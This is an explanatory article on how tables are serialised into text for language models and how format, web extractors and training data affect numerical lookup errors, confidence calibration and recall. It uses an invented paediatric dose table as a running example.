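# How the text form given to tables affects numerical errors and confidence in language models

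## How tables become text and how errors are counted

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits, and adds more tokens one at a time. Many people now use these models to get figures out of tables in documents such as company reports and prescribing guides. A table is a grid, but a sequence of tokens has only one dimension, so someone, or more usually a piece of software, first has to write the table out as one line of text. This step is called serialisation, or sometimes linearisation. The same table can be serialised in many ways, and the choice can change which number the model returns, even when each version contains exactly the same numbers.

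Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write the probability that a model gives to an answer as a product with one factor for each token. Spelled out, the product is

$$P(a_1 a_2 \dots a_T \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \cdot P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \cdots P(a_T \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1})$$

Here q is the prompt and the a's are the T tokens of the answer, in order. Each factor is the probability of the next token given everything before it. The formula has no terms for rows or columns, and line breaks and commas are tokens like any others. The model has to infer which heading and row label a number belongs to from separators like these and from the order of the tokens.

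Tables are serialised, or turned into text, at three points. The first is the collection of training data, when developers run an extractor, a program that turns a web page's HTML, including any tables, into plain text. What the model later answers with no table in the prompt (closed-book recall) depends on that text. The second is search. Search systems serialise tables to represent them by embeddings, lists of numbers chosen so that similar texts lie close together. They use the embeddings for retrieval, which means finding documents or tables and placing them in the prompt before the model answers. The third is the prompt itself. The form often depends on where the table came from rather than on a deliberate choice. The survey *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025) associates HTML and Markdown with the web, LaTeX with PDF documents, and JSON and key-value pairs with code. One table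 can easily have a different form at each of the three points.

### One dose table in five text forms

Take an invented medicine whose dose depends on body weight.

| Body weight (kg) | Single dose (mg) | Daily maximum (mg) | Volume per dose (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 600 | 5 |
| 20 | 300 | 1,200 | 10 |
| 30 | 450 | 1,800 | 15 |
| 40 | 600 | 2,400 | 20 |

CSV, short for comma-separated values, gives the column names once, on the first line, and then one row per line. Down to the 20 kg row the table looks like this:

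```
weight_kg,single_dose_mg,daily_max_mg,volume_ml
10,150,600,5
20,300,1200,10
```

Seven entries separate the name `single_dose_mg` from the 300: two more column names, the whole 10 kg row and the 20. For the single dose at 40 kg, the gap is fifteen entries, and it grows with every row.

The CSV here deliberately omits the comma in the printed table's 1,200. *RFC 4180* (Shafranovich, 2005), the usual reference for the format, specifies that commas separate fields and that every line should have the same number of fields. Software that copies the printed number without putting quotation marks around it produces `20,300,1,200,10`. Matching these values to the header in order then gives a daily maximum of 1 mg and a volume of 200 ml. A strict CSV parser would reject a line of five fields under a header of four, but a prompt has no parser. The result is a silent failure, meaning that the extraction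 goes wrong without an error message reaching the model or the user.

Markdown, a light markup for plain text, separates cells with vertical bars:

```
| weight_kg | single_dose_mg | daily_max_mg | volume_ml |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 300 | 1200 | 10 |
```

The rules in pulldown-cmark's *gfm table* allow only one header row, followed by a row of hyphens. Many published tables have two levels of heading, for example "Dose" printed above the columns for single dose and daily maximum. A Markdown table has no row for the upper level, so the converter must drop it or merge it into the column names below.

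HTML, the markup of web pages, wraps every cell in tags:

```
<tr><td>20</td><td>300</td><td>1200</td><td>10</td></tr>
```

The tags show where each cell begins and ends, and HTML can also represent cells that span several columns. The tags add nine characters to each cell, and a plain `<td>` still doesn't include the column name. A reader has to count to the second cell and go back to the header to find out what the 300 is.

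JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, usually makes each row a record of its own:

```
{"weight_kg": 20, "single_dose_mg": 300, "daily_max_mg": 1200, "volume_ml": 10}
```

In JSON, each value comes directly after its column name in every row, which makes the text longer. *JTON* (2026), which proposes a more compact variant of JSON, points out that a table with k columns and n rows repeats its k names n times. The dose table therefore contains sixteen names in JSON and four in CSV, and its JSON form takes about three times as many characters (a little over 310 against 105).

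Key-value text does the same with less punctuation:

```
weight_kg: 20; single_dose_mg: 300; daily_max_mg: 1200; volume_ml: 10
```

### Row by row or column by column

All five examples are row-major: they finish one row before they start the next. A column-major text finishes one column first:

```
weight_kg: 10 20 30 40
single_dose_mg: 150 300 450 600
daily_max_mg: 600 1200 1800 2400
volume_ml: 5 10 15 20
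```

JSON can also store a table as one list per column, so knowing that a model was given JSON is not enough to tell whether it received the table row by row or column by column.

The order of the cells determines which values are adjacent in the text. In the row-major CSV, the 300 is between 20 and 1200, the weight and the daily maximum from its own row. In the column-major text, it is between 150 and 450, the single doses for the lighter and the heavier child. In row-major order, neighbouring cells of the same column are as many places apart as the table has columns, so they are farther apart in a wide table. In column-major order, neighbouring cells of the same row are about as many places apart as the table has rows, so they are farther apart in a long table.

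For the 300, counting both names and values as entries, the forms compare as follows.

| Form | Times each column name appears | Entries between the column name and the 300 | Entries between the weight 20 and the 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Markdown | 1 | 7, plus the row of hyphens | 0 |
| HTML | 1 | 7, plus tags | 0 |
| JSON, one record per row | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Key-value | 4 | 0 | 1 |
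| Column-major, named lists | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Only JSON records and key-value text keep the 300 close to both its column name and its weight, and they do so by repetition. The counts measure only the distance between these items, so experiments are needed to show whether closeness helps a model.

### Ways to get one dose wrong

"What is the single dose at 20 kg?" is a lookup question, because answering it means reading one cell without any calculation. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) define a lookup by a condition that picks out the row (here, weight equals 20) and a target column. The answer is the value in the cell where the row and column meet, which here is 300.

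An answer of 1,200 is a wrong-column error, because it is the daily maximum from the correct row. A parent who trusted it would give four times the correct dose. If the model answers 450, the number comes from the correct column but the 30 kg row. This wrong-row error would lead to one and a half times the correct dose.

A wrong answer that does not come from another cell may contain an altered digit, or it may be an invented or remembered value. Altering a digit produces a value such as 350 or 3,000, which looks similar to the true value but is not always close to it in size. An invented value, such as 275, matches no cell and has no visible origin. A remembered value comes from training. If an earlier edition of the guide gave 250 mg at 20 kg, and the training data included that edition, the model may answer 250 even with the current table in the prompt. A reader would need the old edition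 to tell that 250 was remembered and 275 was invented.

*TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions about tables, makes a similar distinction between answers from the wrong cell and answers from outside the table. The distinction matters for building safeguards because a program can easily check whether a number occurs in the table. That check catches 275, 250, 350 and 3,000 but misses 1,200 and 450, which are both in the table, in milligrams, and look like doses.

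An error can't always be traced to a specific cell. The dose table contains 600 twice, so a model that answers 600 may have read the single dose at 40 kg or the daily maximum at 10 kg, or it may have changed one digit of 300. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by using test tables in which no value repeats, but published tables rarely meet that condition.

### Scoring the answers

Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers that equal the reference answer, usually after a light clean-up of spaces and capital letters. If the reference answer is "300" and a model replies "The single dose at 20 kg is 300 mg", strict matching counts the reply as wrong. A scoring program that takes the first number in the reply would also mark it wrong, because it would read 20. A low strict score can therefore mean that a model misreads tables or only that its replies contain extra words. Ahsan and colleagues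 also report a relaxed score, which accepts a longer reply if it contains the full correct answer. Relaxed scoring can accept bad replies, such as "either 300 or 450".

Exact match also ignores the size of an error and the harm it could cause. It counts 310, 1,200 and "I cannot read this table" as one error each, even though, for a dose, these replies could differ greatly in the harm they cause. The third reply is an abstention, meaning that the model declines to give a value because the evidence does not support one.

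Differences in accuracy are given in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A fall from 80% to 60% is 20 points, or a quarter of the original accuracy, and it doubles the number of errors. Points can mislead when accuracy is high, because a fall from 98% to 96% also doubles the errors but is only 2 points.

Format agreement is the share of answers that match when a model receives the same table in several text formats. Measuring it requires no reference answer. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, but they can also match and all be wrong, as when a model incorrectly returns 1,200 from both CSV and Markdown.

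### Scoring the confidence

Stated confidence is the probability a model gives, when asked, that its answer is right. Researchers can also compute a confidence from the token probabilities in the formula above. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of these probabilities so that an answer does not score low just because it is long. Stated and computed confidence can differ for the same answer, and a user normally sees only the stated one. The measures below work for either.

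Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Suppose a model answers ten lookups on the dose table, with these made-up results.

| Query | Answer | Correct? | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single dose, 10 kg | 150 | yes | 0.95 |
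| Single dose, 20 kg | 1,200 | no (300) | 0.90 |
| Single dose, 30 kg | 450 | yes | 0.95 |
| Single dose, 40 kg | 600 | yes | 0.95 |
| Daily maximum, 10 kg | 600 | yes | 0.90 |
| Daily maximum, 20 kg | 1,200 | yes | 0.95 |
| Daily maximum, 30 kg | 2,400 | no (1,800) | 0.90 |
| Daily maximum, 40 kg | 2,400 | yes | 0.90 |
| Volume, 10 kg | 5 | yes | 0.60 |
| Volume, 20 kg | 15 | no (10) | 0.60 |

Accuracy is 70% and average confidence is 86%, so the model is overconfident. (Ten answers settle very little, of course. A standard 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from about 40% to 89%.)

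Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

N is the number of answers, M is the number of bins, and |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m; acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, and the top bin covers confidences from 0.9 to 1. Eight of the ten answers fall in that bin, with a mean confidence of 0.925 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.175. The other two answers have a confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.5, a gap of 0.1. The ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.175 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.16.

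Guo and colleagues draw the same bins but put a boundary value into the lower one. The four answers at exactly 0.90, half of them wrong, then have their own bin, so their overconfidence is no longer offset by the slight underconfidence at 0.95. The ECE becomes 0.20, although the model has not changed. Stated confidences are often round numbers, which can fall on bin boundaries, so small differences in ECE between two papers deserve little weight unless both binned answers the same way.

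AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. Two of the wrong answers have a confidence of 0.90. Each is below four right answers and tied with two, so each contributes 5. The third, at 0.60, is below six and tied with one, so it contributes 6.5. The total is 16.5 out of 21, an AUROC of 0.79.

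One measure can improve while the other gets worse. If every confidence in the list were 0.70, the ECE would drop to zero, because the model is right 70% of the time, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this case as the reason to report both. If every confidence were halved instead, the order of the answers would stay the same, so the AUROC would remain 0.79, but the ECE would rise to 0.27.

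Even when the AUROC is respectable, a user who checks only low-confidence answers can miss errors. A pharmacist who checks every answer with a confidence below 0.80 will catch the wrong volume and also check one correct answer. The pharmacist will miss the wrong single dose of 1,200 mg, which has a confidence of 0.90, and the wrong daily maximum. To catch all three errors, the pharmacist would have to check every answer below 0.95, which is six out of ten answers.

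## Converting web tables into training text

Web pages supply most of the text on which developers train language models. Many of those pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive of raw HTML. An extractor removes the menus, advertisements and footers from each page and writes the rest as plain text. Filters then drop pages that look too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, another program removes near-duplicates, and a tokeniser splits the remaining text into tokens.

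All the later steps work from the extractor's output, not the HTML, so they can't recover a cell that the extractor loses. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about extraction mistakes in general. Such losses also limit closed-book recall, because a model can't learn a dose from a page whose dose table never reached the training text.

Most builders of open training sets have run a single extractor on every page. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline used resiliparse, FineWeb-Edu used trafilatura and Nemotron-CC used jusText. DCLM's developers preferred resiliparse for its speed, and Nemotron-CC's preferred jusText to trafilatura because more text survived their quality filter; neither stated reason concerns tables.

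### What each extractor does to a table

jusText mostly deletes tables. It cuts a page into blocks and keeps those that look like running prose, judging by their length, their links and their stopwords, the small function words such as "the" and "of". NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.justext*, which documents one version of the tool, gives a default lower length limit of 70 characters. All sixteen numbers in the dose table, with spaces between them, come to 60 characters and contain no stopwords at all. The deletion is deliberate. Masaryk University's Natural Language Processing Centre's *JusText*, a description from the university where the tool originated, lists tables next to navigation and advertisements among the things it removes.

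trafilatura tries to write a table in Markdown, which marks the boundaries between cells, but it can lose what was in them. Li and colleagues show a page from a Pokémon encyclopedia with a long table of the moves that one creature learns. In trafilatura's version almost all of the moves are missing. A smaller case comes from the code-hosting site GitHub, where the user mikhainin, in *List element inside a table is lost*, reported a table of days and times from which trafilatura returned the days without the times. Switching table extraction off brought the times back. The maintainers later fixed the fault, but only for users who turn on an option that favours recall, meaning that the tool keeps more text at the risk of keeping junk.

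resiliparse puts spaces, or sometimes line breaks, between cells and adds no other marks. It tends to keep the contents and lose the boundaries. In the same Pokémon table, the creature learns the move Water Gun at level 10, and the move has a power of 40. resiliparse writes the level as 1010 and the power as 04040. (Presumably the page's code holds a second, hidden copy of each number for sorting, and the tool joined the two.) Yu and colleagues give a worse example, from a page about a business jet. One row of its table lists the country of origin, the year of the first flight, the number built, the number in service, the crew and the passengers:

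```
USA 2002 225 225 2 8 - 12
```

resiliparse turns it into this:

```
USA200222522528 - 12
```

Every digit is still there, but without the original page a reader can't tell where one number ends and the next begins.

### How a blank cell moves a dose

The following is an illustration and not the output of a test run. Suppose the dose table leaves the single dose at 20 kg blank, perhaps because a footnote gives it. The HTML still has a cell there, an empty one, and Markdown would show it as two bars with nothing between them. In space-separated text, an empty cell leaves only some extra white space. According to Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, the documentation for its text function, the tool collapses consecutive white space characters. The table would then read:

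```
Body weight (kg) Single dose (mg) Daily maximum (mg) Volume per dose (ml)
10 150 600 5
20 1,200 10
30 450 1,800 15
40 600 2,400 20
```

The 20 kg row has only three entries, and the 1,200 is now second, where every other row has its single dose. Anyone who reads by position gets a single dose of 1,200 mg and a daily maximum of 10 mg. Nothing in the text marks the gap, though a careful person might notice that the row is short, or that 1,200 fits better between 600 and 1,800 than between 150 and 450. The header doesn't help much either, because the column names contain spaces and nothing shows where each of the four names ends in its thirteen words.

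A row like this in a prompt can make one answer wrong, but in training text it is one example among billions, and a few such rows probably do little harm to a model's general ability to read tables. Li and colleagues note that resiliparse sometimes merges columns, but they did not count how often.

### Training models on the three versions

Li and colleagues selected pages from the raw HTML before running any extractor, so that they could compare the three extractors fairly on the same pages. They looked for tables with header cells, at least ten rows, at least three columns, and the same number of columns in every row. Many of the tables that passed were clothing size charts, forum indexes and empty calendars, so they trained a small text classifier to filter the pages further. The good examples included tables from English Wikipedia and .gov sites, and the bad ones included tables from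 shops, forums and weather pages. They kept a page if at least one of its tables scored above 0.75.

The resulting collection, called CC-Tables, comes to 62 billion tokens when resiliparse extracts the pages, 59 billion with trafilatura and only 21 billion with jusText. The selection favours long, regular tables. Tables with merged cells, which are the hardest to convert, would often have failed the test for equal columns.

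Next they trained models with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 138 billion tokens each. The mix was 80% general web text from DCLM-Baseline and 20% CC-Tables pages, and these models differed only in the extractor used for the table pages. They also trained a comparison model on twice as many tokens, none of them from CC-Tables.

Li and colleagues tested models on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, with the table included in the prompt. Each model answered 100 questions, with each question's table given in seven different text formats. The answers were scored by F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference. When the answer is a single number, F1 is close to exact match, so 1,200 instead of 300 gets no credit, whereas a partly correct name gets some.

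They had to repair the scoring software first. The original version wrapped each answer in brackets and quotation marks and then counted those marks as words. When both the answer and the reference were one word long, the four marks always matched and made up four of the five tokens, so a wrong word would have earned an F1 of 0.8.

With the repaired scoring, the model without table pages scored 1.1 out of 100. The scores of the other models are below, with the main experiment in the middle row.

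| Share of table pages in the mix | resiliparse | trafilatura | jusText |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 11.9 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 12.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

In the main experiment, the resiliparse model scored 8.2 points higher than the trafilatura model and 10.3 higher than the jusText model. The general web text in all these runs came from resiliparse, so a mismatch between extraction styles might have lowered the other two models' scores. Li and colleagues checked this at the 50% share by using the same tool for both parts of the mix. The trafilatura model then scored 2.7 and the jusText model 1.7, so a mismatch does not explain the gap.

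The jusText model also serves as a control, because it trained on the same pages with most of the tables removed. It did hardly better than a model trained on none of those pages, so the resiliparse model seems to have learned from the tables rather than from the topics of the pages around them. A modest number of tables produced most of the gain, since raising their share from 10% to 50% added only 2.3 points.

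Even the best of these scores is only roughly one right answer in eight, and the models are small and lightly trained by current standards. The results show that the choice of extractor can matter a great deal, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a leading model of 2026.

### The same winner in every prompt format

An obvious explanation is familiarity. A model trained on space-separated tables might do well when the prompt contains them, and the same might be true of Markdown. If familiarity were the only factor, each model would outperform the others on the format it was trained on.

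Li and colleagues broke the scores down by the format of the table in the prompt. Each model did better with the more familiar format, which was space-separated tables for the resiliparse model and Markdown for the trafilatura model. But the resiliparse model beat the trafilatura model in all seven formats, including Markdown, so what it had learned from plain rows of numbers carried over to tables with bars and tags. Li and colleagues name JSON as the exception to this general pattern of transfer, although the resiliparse model was ahead there too. Matching the prompt to the training text may still help a given model, but it can't explain the gap between these two.

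### Why standard benchmarks hid the difference

Developers had good reason to think the extractors interchangeable, because models trained on their output scored about the same on the benchmarks developers used. The usual benchmark for this kind of training data, Core, averages 22 tasks in areas such as commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension and world knowledge, but table reading is not among them. When Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on ordinary web text, the Core scores were 42.6 with resiliparse, 41.9 with trafilatura and 41.2 with jusText. At 1 billion parameters, they repeated the training three times for two of the tools. resiliparse averaged 28.3 and trafilatura 28.6, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0, so the difference was well within the variation between runs.

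Yu and colleagues found the same in September 2026 with four extractors, these three and a newer one that uses a small language model. With models of 1.4 billion parameters, all four scored within 0.003 of each other on Core, a scale where 1 is perfect, so a tool that deletes tables scored almost the same as one that keeps them.

The training sets also differ greatly, despite the similar averages. Li and colleagues applied the same filters to the output of each of the three tools and compared which pages were left. Only 39% of the pages passed with more than one tool. The filters are applied to the extracted text, so a page can pass when extracted with one tool and fail when extracted with another.

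Similar Core scores can mislead someone choosing a finished model to read tables. DCLM-7B-8k, whose training text was extracted with resiliparse, scores 56.0 on Core, and Meta's Llama-3-8B scores 56.5. On WikiTableQuestions, DCLM-7B-8k scores 5.0 and Llama-3-8B scores 29.3.

### Repairing a finished model

Li and colleagues then tried to close this gap. Training usually ends with a cooldown, in which developers gradually reduce the size of the model's updates and often use their best data. Li and colleagues took DCLM-7B-8k from before its cooldown and ran a new one with 80% general text and 20% CC-Tables pages extracted with resiliparse. The score on WikiTableQuestions rose from 5.0 to 22.7. This gain of 17.7 points closed about 73% of the original 24.3-point gap to Llama-3-8B.

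The gain had a price. Core fell by 2.3 points, and so did the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, by 1.4. To win some of this back, they averaged the parameters of the new model with those of the original:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

Here θ is the full list of parameters and α is the weight of the new model. When α = 1, the original model contributes nothing.

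| Model | WikiTableQuestions | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 29.3 | 56.5 | 66.2 |
| DCLM-7B-8k, original | 5.0 | 56.0 | 63.7 |
| New cooldown, α = 1 | 22.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 |
| New cooldown, α = 0.90 | 22.8 | 54.7 | 62.6 |
| New cooldown, α = 0.85 | 22.4 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
| New cooldown, α = 0.80 | 18.8 | 56.1 | 63.0 |

At 0.85, the model keeps nearly all of its new skill and loses only 0.3 points on Core, though it still scores a point lower on MMLU. At 0.80, the table score drops another 3.6 points, so the setting needs some care.

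A model that reads tables badly may have seen too few of them, and adding more table pages late in training can help a lot without retraining from scratch. The experiment does not show which extractor is better, because Li and colleagues ran the new cooldown only with resiliparse text. A cooldown with trafilatura's tables might have helped as well.

### What else could explain the gap

It would be easy to conclude that spaces are a better training format for tables than Markdown. The experiment doesn't establish that.

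Random variation between training runs is the least serious concern. Two runs with identical data can produce somewhat different models, and Li and colleagues say they could not fully measure this variation at 7 billion parameters. But their tests of different mixes provide a partial check. Three runs with resiliparse tables scored between 10.1 and 12.4, while eight runs with the other tools' tables scored between 1.5 and 3.7. Chance is unlikely to separate the two groups so clearly.

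The choice of questions is a larger source of noise, since all the runs used the same 100. Putting each question in seven formats gives 700 prompts but not 700 independent questions. The standard error from this choice is at most about 3 points for a score of 11.9 and 2 points for a score of 3.7. With a different set of questions, resiliparse would probably still lead, but the 2.1-point gap between trafilatura and jusText might disappear.

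The training texts differ in content as well as table format, which makes the results hard to interpret. trafilatura changes the separators and sometimes loses cells, so the model trained on its output may have done badly because of the Markdown, the missing numbers, or both. The token counts are similar, at 59 and 62 billion, but numbers could still be missing because Markdown's bars and hyphens take up tokens that might otherwise have been data. The tools also differ in how much of the surrounding text they keep, and a sentence that explains a table could help a model learn to read it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out either missing cells or differences in surrounding text as a cause. A cleaner experiment would extract every cell once, write the same cells with spaces in one version and bars in the other, and train a model on each.

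Some older evidence supports blaming the Markdown. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) reports that Markdown harmed models trained mainly on web data, compared with plain text, and that Meta's developers removed all Markdown markers from their web text. Li and colleagues suggest that their result may echo this finding. However, the Llama finding concerns general performance. The report gives no figures for it, and the passage does not mention tables.

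The test also does not show which kind of error the extractors cause. WikiTableQuestions mixes simple lookup with questions that require counting, comparing or adding up. A model may fail because it cannot find the right cell or because it cannot do the arithmetic, and an average F1 does not separate the two. Li and colleagues did not sort the wrong answers into values from the wrong row, values from the wrong column and invented values. It is therefore unknown whether the resiliparse model's advantage lies in simple lookup, which matters most to someone who needs a dose from a table.

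### Extraction that keeps the table's structure

A better extractor should keep both the boundaries that resiliparse loses and the contents that trafilatura loses. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built one, called MinerU-HTML, in *AICC*. A small language model labels each block of a page as main content or not. It can only choose between these two labels, so it cannot invent text. The tool is designed to keep each data table in one block. It then writes simple tables in Markdown and leaves those with merged cells in HTML.

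They measured how well the tool keeps a table's structure by comparing the extracted table with a correct version, each as a tree of rows and cells:

$$\mathrm{TEDS}(T_a, T_b) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{EditDist}(T_a, T_b)}{\max(|T_a|, |T_b|)}$$

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other, and the denominator is the size of the larger tree. A perfect copy scores 1. MinerU-HTML scored 0.74, trafilatura 0.34 and resiliparse 0.02.

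That order is the reverse of what Li and colleagues found when they trained models on text from the two older tools. Both results can be right. Space-separated text has almost no tree of cells, so its structure score is close to zero even if every number is present and in order, while a Markdown table with several empty cells still gets credit for its shape. A high structure score is desirable in itself, but on this evidence it does not predict what a model will learn from the text.

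Ma, Qiu and colleagues also trained two models, each with 1.5 billion parameters and on 62 billion tokens. One was trained on text that MinerU-HTML extracted from two Common Crawl snapshots, and the other on text that trafilatura extracted from the same snapshots, with identical filtering. Average accuracy over 13 benchmarks was 50.82% with MinerU-HTML and 49.74% with trafilatura.

This is a fair test of extraction as a whole, but it does not isolate tables, because the two versions of each page differ throughout. MinerU-HTML's documents are 1.16 times as long on average, and it preserves computer code and formulas much better. None of the 13 benchmarks tests table reading. The largest gain, 1.93 points, was in general knowledge, where extra text of any sort might help.

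The difference is also small compared with the fluctuation in scores during training. Ma, Qiu and colleagues tested both models at 15 points during training, and the MinerU-HTML model was ahead at 14 of them, which suggests a real advantage. But near the end, its average fell from 50.43% to 49.61% between neighbouring checkpoints, putting it marginally behind the trafilatura model, and then rose to 50.64%. The paper does not test these two models on table questions, which would be far more informative.

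### When a language model cleans the text

Developers increasingly use language models for extraction and cleaning, which can repair some of the damage. Yu and colleagues' own tool, ReScraper, starts from a rendering of the whole page that puts each table row on its own line. A small model then lists the lines to delete. The business jet's row keeps its spaces, but "8 - 12" is still one cell that looks like three entries.

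The risk changes when the model writes text as well as deleting it. ReScraper rewrites some pages that it would otherwise discard. Yu and colleagues checked the rewrites with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts through embeddings, and got an average of 0.89 out of 1. This suggests that the rewrites keep a page's general content, but it doesn't guarantee that they keep the numbers, because changing one dose from 300 to 3,000 would barely affect a whole document's score.

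*Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), a training set for mathematics, relies on a similar combination. The text browser Lynx first lays out each page much as a person would see it, and a model with 14 billion parameters then removes clutter, converts formulas to LaTeX and corrects typographical errors. The layout step should suit tables, since it keeps rows and columns in place. The correction step could alter numbers, which would be a particular concern in a table of doses, so it needs a separate check that every number is unchanged. Comparing the digits before and after is an easy way to do this.

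### What developers disclose about tables

Reports on finished models tend to describe mathematics and code in more detail than tables. The Llama 3 report states that Meta's custom extractor preserved the structure of pages with mathematics and code, but its account of text extraction doesn't mention tables. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on a more recent NVIDIA model, describes a 428-billion-token dataset drawn from web pages that contain code. The developers rendered those pages with Lynx to preserve the code's layout and indentation, and they standardised the equations to LaTeX. The description of this dataset doesn't mention tables either.

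A disclosed processing step can affect tables in ways its description doesn't mention. Meta's developers removed any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents, and noted that this also removed some good text. If a website printed the same header on its own line above hundreds of dose tables, one for each medicine, a rule like this would delete the header but keep the rows, which differ from page to page. The training text would then contain correct doses with no column names. It is unknown whether this happened to any real table in Llama's training text.

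According to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), which studies how Markdown influences the way models write, no precise estimate of Markdown's share of training text is publicly available. Someone choosing a model to read tables usually can't look up which table formats it was trained on. Testing the candidates on tables like the ones they will read is more reliable than relying on general benchmark scores.

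## Recalling numbers that appeared in tables during training

Even if a dose table's numbers reach the training text intact, a model asked for the single dose at 20 kg without the table must recall it from memory. Models are poor at this even for facts from well-known tables. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions about facts in Wikipedia tables, each with a list of three to ten items as its answer. The score (F1) combined the share of a model's items that were right with the share of the right items that it found. With extended reasoning switched off, no model reached 37%. Every model did much better with the Wikipedia page in the prompt, so the main difficulty was recall rather than writing lists. In *Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 reached an F1 of at most 19.6% when asked to rebuild 100 Wikipedia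 tables from memory.

These scores don't show that tables caused the errors. Wikipedia often gives the same fact in both a table and a sentence, and Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran didn't include a matching set of questions about facts from ordinary prose.

### Reciting a text and answering questions about it

A model can reproduce a text word for word and still be unable to answer a question about it. This is hard to study on real web text, because the model may have seen the question in training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work. In the basic version, each person had one six-sentence biography, with the facts always in the same order. The first sentence gave the person's name, and the rest used pronouns.

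The researchers trained a small model (124 million parameters) from scratch on only these biographies, going through them 540 times. They then trained it on questions and answers about half of the people, so that it learned what a question looks like. Finally, they tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies it had already seen.

During the first stage the model predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. It answered 9.7% of the test questions. A model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, had the same problem. What helped was restating the facts:

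| Biographies per person in training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, differently worded, fixed order | 41% |
| Five, same sentences, random orders | 70% |
| Five, differently worded, random orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the words just before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the combination of earlier facts, such as birth date and university, rather than to the name. A question that gives only the name lacks those facts. When the model had trained on five reworded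 and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier identified the employer almost perfectly straight after the name.

In the basic version, the birth date always came right after the name, and the model answered 33% of birth date questions correctly but did poorly on the other questions.

### Why a table may be a hard case

Allen-Zhu and Li did not train on tables, so applying their result to tables is an inference. But the resemblance is fairly close, because a published table often gives a number once, in one layout, with the values in every row in the same order. In `20,300,1200,10`, the 300 comes right after the weight, much as the birth date comes right after the name. The volume comes last, with two numbers between it and the weight. A model could learn to continue this row perfectly and still fail to connect the 10 ml with the 20 kg.

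Table rows identify their subject less clearly than the biographies did. Each invented person had a unique name, but many tables have rows that begin with 20, and the name of the medicine may appear only in the page title. When every sentence in the biographies used the full name instead of a pronoun, the classifier could identify the employer more than half of the time before the text mentioned it, up from about 2%. Even JSON records and key-value text don't normally repeat the name of the medicine for every row.

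If the inference is right, models should recall columns next to the row label better than those farther from it. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Real models may also do better than the small one did. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the training from the start, accuracy on the other half rose to 86.6%, even with one biography per person, though the mix was extreme, with four questions for every biography. They also found that giving some people many varied biographies improved the answers about people who had only one. Web training data contains many facts in varied wordings, which may help a model somewhat in recalling a dose that appeared only once.

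In a more realistic setting, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed training OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on its usual text and inserted passages about invented subjects. Each passage appeared once, ten times word for word, or ten times in different wordings. They tracked the probability the model gave to the right words, both in a sentence from the passage and in a paraphrase of that sentence. With varied wording, these two probabilities were almost equal. Identical copies raised both probabilities more at first, but the gain faded faster, and the two methods ended up with similar results. A model may therefore still learn usable information from a dose table that many websites copy exactly, although completing a sentence is an easier test than answering a question.

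*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) also found a benefit from varied text. A 7-billion-parameter model did best on factual multiple-choice questions after training on a mixture of blogs, forum posts and textbooks that restated the same material.

### Comparing tables with sentences

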